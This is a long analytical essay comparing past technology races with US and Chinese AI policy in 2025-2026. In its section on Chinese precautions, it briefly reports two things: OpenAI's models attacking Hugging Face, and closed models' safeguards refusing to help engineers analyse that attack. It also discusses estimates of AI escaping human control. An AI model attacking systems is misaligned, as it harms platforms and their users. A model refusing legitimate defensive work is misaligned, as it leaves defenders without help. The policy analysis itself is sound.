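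The United States gave up little by this decision because it still had nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against Americans, the United States would respond with a nuclear attack. It could therefore give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to agree. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), published by the Richard Nixon Foundation, gives Nixon much of the credit for the treaty that followed, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. But Britain had proposed such a treaty before Nixon acted. The final treaty banned countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections.

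The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had no proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, another of its leaders, later wrote that despite Nixon's example he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

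This case shows that a state can give up a weapon that works, and that its rivals may not follow. The Soviet deception did not harm the United States, but the United States had never relied on Soviet honesty, because its nuclear weapons would have deterred a germ attack anyway. Before declining a race, a state needs to ask what it could fall back on if a rival cheated. Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons would be enough to protect a state whose rival cheated on AI.

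The defensive research that Nixon kept (National Security Archive, 2001) may also have done harm. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists, in attacks that killed five Americans. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before standing trial, and outside reviewers thought the scientific evidence against him was less conclusive than the FBI had claimed.

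### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". This time the threat was real, because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads that could reach American cities, and the doubts were about the proposed defence.

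A shield against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect. If an enemy launches 10,000 warheads and the defence stops 99 percent of them, 100 still get through. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could ever trust the software, which would have to work the first time it was used, in a war nobody could rehearse. Two years later, a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that it would take at least another decade of intensive research just to find out whether beam weapons could provide such a defence.

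Paul Nitze, who had helped write the alarming Gaither report in 1957, was advising the Reagan administration on arms control when he gave a speech in February 1985 setting two tests that a missile defence had to pass before the United States deployed it. It had to be able to survive an attack on itself, since otherwise it would tempt the enemy to strike it first. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them.

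Suppose the Soviets can add a warhead for $5 million and the Americans have to spend $10 million to stop it. If the Soviets spend $1 billion on 200 more warheads, the Americans have to spend $2 billion to stay as safe as before. The Americans will lose that competition however clever their technology is. If stopping a warhead costs less than adding one, the Soviets have good reason to stop building missiles. Officials could apply this test without agreeing on how likely a Soviet attack was, because it depends only on what it would cost one side to add a warhead and the other to stop it.

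SDI never passed Nitze's tests. The United States had spent about $30 billion on it by 1993, when the Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form. Podvig (2013), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that the programme never produced anything resembling a workable defence.

Some supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had hoped it would at least convince the Soviets that spending on missiles was futile. According to Podvig, it instead prompted Moscow to begin several projects in the mid-1980s to build better long-range missiles that could get through such a shield. In another work, *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig draws on official Soviet documents that show serious concern about SDI but suggest it was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control.

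Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, disagrees. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he accepts that nobody ever built a true Star Wars system but thinks the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the Americans kept SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. SDI clearly mattered to Gorbachev, but on that occasion it was an obstacle to an agreement.

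Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles early in 1987, and the two countries signed a treaty banning them that December. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly urged Gorbachev to drop it, arguing that the Soviet Union could overcome a missile shield cheaply, which was Nitze's second test applied from the Soviet side. Podvig's evidence is stronger than Yonas's because it comes from documents of the time, whereas Yonas is judging a programme he helped to run. But official papers may not record everything that worried Soviet leaders, so the programme may still have had a smaller effect.

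A small chance of stopping a nuclear attack was probably worth some research. But SDI cost far more than Szilard's 1939 chain-reaction test, and the Soviets began preparing to defeat it long before anyone knew whether it would work.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry held a conference in Tokyo to present a ten-year plan for a new generation of computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language. Japanese companies had already taken much of the world market for cars and memory chips, and the ministry aimed to overtake the American computer industry, according to Donahue in *The Next Generation Computer*.

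According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European officials left the conference thinking that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. In a 1980s paper that the Nautilus Institute posted in 2012, Carl Miller described almost unanimous agreement in the United States that the country had to keep its technical dominance in computing for national security. Miller also thought that the Japanese might have done the world "a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

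The loudest warning came from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum in *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book he wrote with Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He may well have been sincere, but he stood to gain if governments spent more on AI.

Nobody seems to have estimated the probability that Japan's computing plan would succeed. Many of those alarmed by the plan treated it as a forecast, a mistake people had also made about Soviet missiles in 1958. Several governments responded with programmes of their own.

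| Programme | Started | Approximate spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | $400 million | Parallel computers for logical reasoning, with almost no commercial use |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983 | $1 billion | Better computer hardware and a vehicle that could follow roads, but no general machine intelligence |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million | Closer ties between universities and companies, but little commercial benefit |

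The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative to build a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals plan battles. All three depended on advances in AI, which came more slowly than the plan required. In the late 1980s the initiative's managers cut spending on AI and put more money into fast, general-purpose computers. The initiative did produce a vehicle that could follow roads, and that research eventually contributed to self-driving cars.

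Britain's programme paid for joint research by companies and universities on chips, software, expert systems and better ways for people to use computers. Industry contributed about £150 million of the cost. The researchers who later evaluated the programme found that it strengthened British research but did not make the country's computer companies more competitive. The European Commission set up a similar programme, ESPRIT. According to the report on the Japanese project's success, this kind of cooperation then became the standard way to organise government-funded research in Europe. The report is held in the project's own archive and may overstate the project's influence, but the new programmes got researchers in different countries working together, which they had rarely done before.

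Japan's researchers finished their machines in 1992 and found almost no customers. They had designed special hardware for programs written as logical rules, but ordinary processors soon improved so much that few people needed it. The AI systems that succeeded decades later learned from data instead of following rules that people had written, so even if Japan had kept the lead that other countries feared, it would have led in an approach that those systems did not use.

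Unlike the missile gap, this mistake had little to do with secrecy. Japan had announced its aims, published its results and invited foreigners to take part. Better spying would not have revealed whether the method would work, because the Japanese did not know either. Governments worrying about a rival's AI today have the same difficulty. They can count chips and data centres, but the result also depends on which ideas turn out to be right.

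Fortunately, the false alarm did little harm. The American programme cost about $100 million a year and trained researchers who were useful whatever Japan did. No government gave up important safety precautions to keep pace, partly because the AI of the 1980s was too weak to be very dangerous. The case is a good reason to be sceptical when someone cites a rival's grand plan as proof that the rival will soon lead. It is much weaker evidence about how far today's AI can go, because current systems already do valuable work, while the Japanese project was still a promise.

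### Quantum code-breaking and Mosca's inequality

Most secure communication on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find those factors quickly. Such a computer could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common system. Nobody has built a quantum computer anywhere near large enough.

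Such a machine could do harm even before it exists, in a sense, because spies can record encrypted messages now and keep them until they can read them. The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple rule for deciding when to act. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years it will take to move to safer encryption, and Z the number of years until someone has a code-breaking machine. The danger exists if

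X + Y > Z.

Classified American documents usually stay secret for 25, 50 or 75 years, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Suppose an agency holds 25-year secrets (X), needs five years to change its encryption (Y), and expects a code-breaking machine in 15 years (Z). Then X + Y is 30, twice Z. A message sent just before the change, in year 5, should stay secret until year 30, but anyone who recorded it can read it from year 15. Even an instant change would come too late for messages the agency has sent in the past ten years.

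Payment-card data needs to stay secret for only five to ten years, and a company that keeps it in the cloud might change its encryption in two. X + Y is then at most 12, so if the machine is 15 years away, the company can wait up to three years. Two organisations that agree completely about the technology can therefore get different answers from the rule.

Its weakness is that Z is a guess. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2025) surveyed 26 experts, who gave a 28 to 49 percent chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years and a 51 to 70 percent chance within 15. A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave a ten-year range of only about 19 to 34 percent. The low end of that range comes from reading the experts' answers pessimistically about the technology, and the high end from reading them optimistically.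 On the 2025 figures, the card company that thinks it can safely wait has a 28 to 70 percent chance of being wrong.

Mosca also has a commercial interest, because he heads a company that works on protection against quantum attacks. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, put the chance of breaking the standard 2,048-bit version of RSA at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. No quantum computer has done so yet, which is consistent with his forecast that a break by 2026 was unlikely.

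More elaborate rules use the whole range of probabilities. *GAUGE* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is to change encryption once the estimated probability of a code-breaking machine passes a threshold. If everyone knew the arrival date, this threshold would reduce to Mosca's inequality. So anyone who sets a deadline is implicitly estimating a probability. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of timing model that produced conflicting recommendations. The models differed in how they represented the machine's arrival, how heavily they discounted the future, and whether they counted the harm from a stolen message when it is stolen or only when it is read.

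### What Washington has ordered

The United States has been preparing for quantum code-breaking for about a decade. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. That year the White House estimated that moving federal systems to this encryption would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, not counting the most sensitive military and intelligence systems.

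The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on 22 June, set earlier deadlines for important federal systems. A separate rule covers new purchases for national security systems, which handle classified and military information.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must resist quantum attack |
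| 31 December 2030 | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on secret keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems must use post-quantum digital signatures |

Keys come before digital signatures because a spy can record a conversation now and work out its key later. A signature proves who sent a message, and an attacker can't forge one until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. The order also calls for a rule that would make many government contractors comply by the end of 2030. It gives no date for less important federal systems, and news reports disagree about whether their deadline is still 2035.

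*OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that each agency must send the White House budget office a plan and move its systems in phases. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that a transition report NIST published in October will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030.

These deadlines may still be too late for the longest-lived secrets. Medical records, for instance, should stay private for the patient's lifetime. If a federal hospital changes its encryption on the last permitted day in 2030, a record it sent the day before might need protection until 2080 or later. But on the surveyed experts' figures, a code-breaking machine is more likely than not to exist by about 2040. Agencies with such records should therefore change their encryption well before the deadline.

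### An unexpected threat from AI

In late 2026 AI gave governments another reason to hurry. On 30 November Anthropic released research that included a new way for a quantum computer to attack some problems on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that using the method against the current standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The long-term worry is that longer keys may add less protection than experts had thought.

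Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a separate problem. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the deadline for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google's target is 2029, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

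The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. The government's position is consistent with the companies' account. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three of its cybersecurity offices, said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but they asked industry to upgrade quickly. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards.

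Agencies that had begun changing their encryption because of quantum computers had therefore also begun to protect themselves against a danger that Mosca's Z did not include. This is the main advantage of preparing over betting on one threat. The lattice results also show that the new encryption may itself need replacing one day. The outside cryptographers recommend combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can swap one method for another.

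### A priority that needs no race

Changing encryption is a high priority with deadlines, senior officials in charge and billions of dollars behind it, yet it does little to provoke a security dilemma. Better American encryption makes foreign spying harder but doesn't help the United States attack anyone, and Americans are no less safe if China makes the change first. The executive order tells the State Department to encourage other countries and their industries to adopt the same standards.

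However, countries are also racing to build the quantum computer itself. *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders* (Stimers, 2026) reports that Trump signed a companion order on the same day, calling for the development of a large-scale quantum computer. A country that had one before its rivals changed their encryption could read their secrets. The two orders show that a government can change its own encryption while it competes to build the computer, and that this defence doesn't depend on winning the race.

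AI is harder to defend against in this way. Cryptographers know what a quantum computer would attack, and they have a substitute that engineers can install. Nobody has an equivalent that would protect a country against every dangerous use of AI or against loss of control. But some of the threat is just as specific, and a power company can replace its old encryption and fix flaws in its software without knowing when AGI will arrive or who will build it.

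### The false alarms that people forget

People can easily choose historical comparisons that suit their argument. Someone who wants a crash programme for AI can cite the atomic bomb, and an opponent can cite the missile gap or the Fifth Generation project. Even a fair-minded reader starts from a biased set of cases, because people write far more about technologies that changed the world than about ones that came to nothing.

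Few people remember the nuclear-powered bomber, for example. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were flying one. The report was wrong. The United States cancelled its own project in 1961 after spending about $1 billion. American intelligence agencies also paid for research on psychic spying from the 1970s to 1995, partly because they had heard that the Soviets were working on it. The research cost about $20 million and produced no intelligence of clear value.

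Suppose governments have been alarmed by a rival's technology 100 times, and ten of the alarms were justified. If historians write about eight of the justified alarms and only eight of the 90 false ones, their readers will think half of such alarms are justified, when the true figure is one in ten. The bias can also work the other way, because a precaution that succeeds may look like a response to a false alarm. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were the reason.

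There are also too few cases to estimate reliably how often such fears prove right. In two of five feared programmes, the Soviet hydrogen bomb and Soviet biological weapons, the rival was building roughly what people feared. In the other three, the German atomic bomb, the Soviet missiles of the late 1950s and the Japanese computers, it was not. If these five were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such fears that prove right would run from about 5 to 85 percent. They are not a random sample, and the count is debatable because Japan was trying to overtake the United States but failed.

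A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Nixon's decision shows that a great power can give up a weapon it could build, and Biopreparat shows that a state can build one despite signing a treaty against it. We can't tell from these cases how often either would happen with AI.

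## How governments are treating transformative AI in 2025 and 2026

On 23 June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). At the time, Anthropic's two most advanced models were off the market because the Commerce Department had made the company withdraw them, which suggests that staying ahead was not the government's only concern. Chinese officials' priorities are equally hard to infer, since Party publications have both warned that AI could threaten human survival and urged the country to seize the lead.

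Governments' orders, spending and bans are better evidence of how they are treating transformative AI than their officials' statements. These actions often show whether a government is preparing for the technology or racing towards it, but almost never how likely it thinks the technology is, because governments rarely give a probability.

### The Manhattan Project that Congress did not create

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most explicit official call to race. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating,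 which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation included no estimate of how likely AGI was, or how much sooner a crash programme would produce it.

Two years later, Congress has not created the programme. One reason may be that companies are already spending on that scale. Private investment in American AI in 2024 exceeded Belfield's estimate of the annual cost of a new Manhattan Project.

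The idea still has supporters. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the commission's recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for government involvement. It argues that private laboratories believe they are about to develop superintelligence and "could be right", and that the technology could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage. It also says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Better protection against spies would be worth paying for even if superintelligence were decades away, but a national project to build superintelligence would be much harder to justify on the mere possibility that the laboratories are right.

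In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order required the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the system working on one of them.

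The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, and the order neither set AGI as a goal nor provided new money. Faster research on materials or fusion would be useful even if AGI never arrived, so the mission is not a race to AGI in the commission's sense. But the order also lists semiconductors among its fields, and better chips would speed up AI development.

### A race in the title, precautions in the text

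The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Many of its more than 90 actions are meant to help American AI companies move faster. Agencies were to remove regulations that hinder AI, approve data centres more quickly, and consider steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

The plan also includes preparatory measures. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test advanced models for national security risks. It proposed a research programme on how AI systems work inside and how to control them, which even their developers understand poorly. It also called for plans to respond to AI incidents and for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to make a pathogen. All of these measures would be useful even if AI did not advance beyond its 2025 capabilities.

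The plan predicts that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. That change is large enough to meet the usual definition of transformative AI, but the plan gives no probability or date for it. The plan also only lists intentions. A year later the Institute for Progress was still asking for money for CAISI, which suggests that funding for testing had not kept up with the plan's ambitions.

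The Pentagon's AGI committee is also a form of preparation. The defence act of December 2025 requires it to study how current research could lead to AGI, examine what rivals are doing, and propose a policy for military use. The act doesn't require an estimate of how likely AGI is, although the committee would find it hard to forecast the technology's path without making one.

### Early access, and the order to Anthropic

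In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

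Early access helps the government prepare, because its testers can try a model before criminals and foreign spies do and find out whether it helps people break into networks or make weapons. This is worth doing whether or not the model is a step towards AGI, though it may delay an American company slightly.

The order to Anthropic is harder to classify. It set a leading American developer back 19 days, so the government was plainly not racing. But the order used an exceptional power, and nobody outside the government can tell what would trigger its use again. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Astronomers who watch for asteroids publish their thresholds in advance, so everyone can check whether a warning follows the rules. Without a published threshold for AI, a company can't know what to avoid, and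 the public can't tell a response to real danger from a political dispute. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, apparently as a punishment.

### Selling chips to the rival

Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Republican leaders in Congress talk in similar terms. Quaggin reports that at an event in June, Senator Jim Banks called the contest a moral race that the country must not lose. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI could create either a superhero or a supervillain, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

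None of these statements defines winning. The winner might be the first country to develop AGI, the one with the strongest AI companies, or the one that uses AI most widely, and Trump's slogan would fit any of these.

American chip export policy is a better guide to what the government believes. Training advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the best ones come from American companies, chiefly Nvidia. A government that put being first above everything else would not sell them to its main rival, but the United States has alternated between tightening and loosening its export rules.

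| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it designed to comply with earlier limits |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres |

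The last change came on 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping. After the meeting, Bessent said the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

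Supporters of chip sales to China hope to earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American products. Opponents reply that every chip sold makes a Chinese model better. A government can reasonably weigh these arguments, but doing so means treating the lead in AI as one interest among several. So the strict race claim, that being first comes before everything else, describes what some American officials say better than what their government has done.

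Restricting chip sales to a rival differs somewhat from racing because it slows the rival without speeding up development at home. A country could spend the extra time on safety, though the United States might not. The US government has not justified either the sales or the restrictions with a published estimate of how likely AGI is or how much a given number of chips would affect who builds it first.

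### China plans for adoption

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI+" plan to spread the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Because these targets measure how widely AI is used, a factory could help meet them with models years behind the best.

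China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 takes the same approach. In it, the government promises to extend "AI+" and use the country's data, factories and many possible applications to raise productivity, according to a passage quoted in *Red Flag Manuscript*'s *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). The article's contributor, Yang Jianlei, argues that AI is a new tool of production and that people do not want it to become a separate kind of mind. Yang also acknowledges that foreign countries still control the supply of the best training chips, and that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's breakthroughs than at making their own.

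AI adoption plans would be good economic policy even if AGI never arrived. They also do little to provoke a security dilemma, since a hospital or steelworks that uses AI doesn't threaten other countries. But armed forces can adopt AI too, and widespread use gives companies the money and data to build better models.

Some writing in the Party press does sound like a call to race. In an August article in the *People's Daily*, *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that AI development was increasingly "winner takes all", and that a country one step behind could find itself on the defensive. They urged China to seize the high ground at the frontier, but they also called speed without stability reckless. Their title, which compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, comes from a speech Xi gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

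### Chinese precautions

In the same speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article of 1 December, describes what this might involve. Regulators would watch high-risk systems closely, developers would keep records that inspectors could check, and a human would be ready to take over. Government departments would rehearse emergencies together. Much of this resembles the American proposals for emergency preparedness. But Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences and was mostly describing what the government should do, so the article is weaker evidence than a rule in force would be.

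China also requires developers to label AI-generated content and has commissioned a mandatory national standard for the security of AI agents, according to Meng (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*. The article also discusses the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It says that safeguards on several closed models stopped them from helping the platform's engineers analyse the attack, so the engineers used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Meng takes this as proof that open models can improve security, but it is one example, and an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

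The incident also prompted the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, to publish a commentary on its website about losing control of AI. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong (2026) repeats Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will escape control completely, and reports Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who call the risk real but doesn't estimate its probability. Zhong also objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI or put their own security above everyone else's.

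China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, nonetheless published an essay in September listing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the country's political regime. At about the same time, Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

Observers disagree about which danger worries Beijing most. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that the government's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, and that it dismissed the latest American warnings of extinction as fearmongering. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published in the same newspaper a day earlier, reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks American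 researchers were warning about. Both accounts may be right, because a government can prepare for loss of control while thinking that unrest is closer, and it can object to a slowdown proposed by companies that are ahead of its own.

### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

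The Chinese phrase 智能爆发 is less definite than its usual English translation, "intelligence explosion". Some Chinese readers take it to mean a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself at an accelerating rate. Some also think the article may express the journal's view and not a change in policy. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.

The subject was not entirely new to official media. In January the *People's Daily* had printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The November article matters mainly because it appeared in *Qiushi*, which is written for Party officials. They may now find it easier to raise the danger at work. That would be useful preparation, but it would not show how much Beijing will spend on the problem or whether it will accept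 limits on its companies. Treating the article as policy would be premature unless a regulation, budget or new agency follows.

### What the laboratories want

The heads of Chinese AI companies make bolder claims about AI than those in the government's plans. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI now seemed certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. His is one of the few statements of probability from anyone involved, but he has a commercial interest in making it because Alibaba sells computing power.

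By late 2026 other Chinese developers were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, another leading developer, is aiming for its next model to train itself entirely, jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's head AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones in self-improving AI as early as June.

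If such a system worked, it could speed up AI research, just as METR found at Anthropic. These companies are therefore racing, at least commercially. It is much less clear whether the state shares their ambitions, because companies everywhere exaggerate to attract investors and talented staff.

### Does China have a policy on superintelligence?

Specialists including Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have noticed the change. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises a news article in which Toner discussed Alibaba's ambitions. The article challenged the common belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

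The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, the English version of an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, takes the more familiar view that the pursuit of superintelligence is an American bet with unclear returns. It says China's leaders have so far preferred to get AI adopted for particular uses. Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but fear that American efforts to win could provoke it to start racing.

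This disagreement arises partly because Toner's example is a company, while the opposite view rests on what the leadership does. jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would explain why they can aim for human-level systems without sounding as alarmed as American researchers. This is one observer's impression, and Alibaba is an obvious exception. Official statements can also be ambiguous in translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or simply AI with many uses.

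Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices both to the constraints on their industry and to Beijing's priorities. If China concentrates on adoption because its leaders prefer it, more chips would change little. But if the reason is that China can't get enough chips, a supply of H200s, or better chips of its own, could turn it towards the frontier quickly. The shortage of Chinese orders for the H200 fits a preference for adoption, but it would also fit a government that wants to race later without depending on Nvidia.

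One of Belfield's signs of a crash programme is that leading researchers stop publishing. Chinese companies, by contrast, release models that anyone can download, and the *People's Daily* praises them for it. Nobody has produced public evidence of a secret Chinese programme that would justify an American one in response, though such a programme could exist alongside the public models, just as Biopreparat hid behind civilian research.

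Foreign observers might also be looking for the wrong thing. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* neither discounts AGI nor treats it as especially probable, but it proposes that advances may take forms most people would not recognise as intelligence. If so, an intelligence agency that watched only for a Chinese version of ChatGPT could miss them.

On present evidence, China has companies that want AGI, officials who want adoption, and a Party journal that has described a danger to humanity from AI, but it doesn't yet have a policy on superintelligence. This doesn't show that China has decided not to race. The assessment could also change faster than the missile estimates of the 1950s did, because much of the talent is already in place.

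### Three summits and two accounts

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their earlier meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). After the September summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communication, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

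The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials now often use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so their use of the term is not evidence that the government expects AI far more capable than humans.

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi proposes that the two countries communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed to this. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

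American officials gave a more specific account. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he offered few actual results, according to Ordoñez (2026) in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*.

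The two accounts are compatible, since "human control" could include control of weapons. But without an agreed text, nobody can say what counts as a major military action or how either country would verify the other's compliance. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments reported that Xi and President Biden had agreed at a meeting that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By China's account, the 2026 meeting added less to that agreement than Bessent claimed.

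Neither leader treated the talks as a reason to stop competing. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which AsiaOne reports he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

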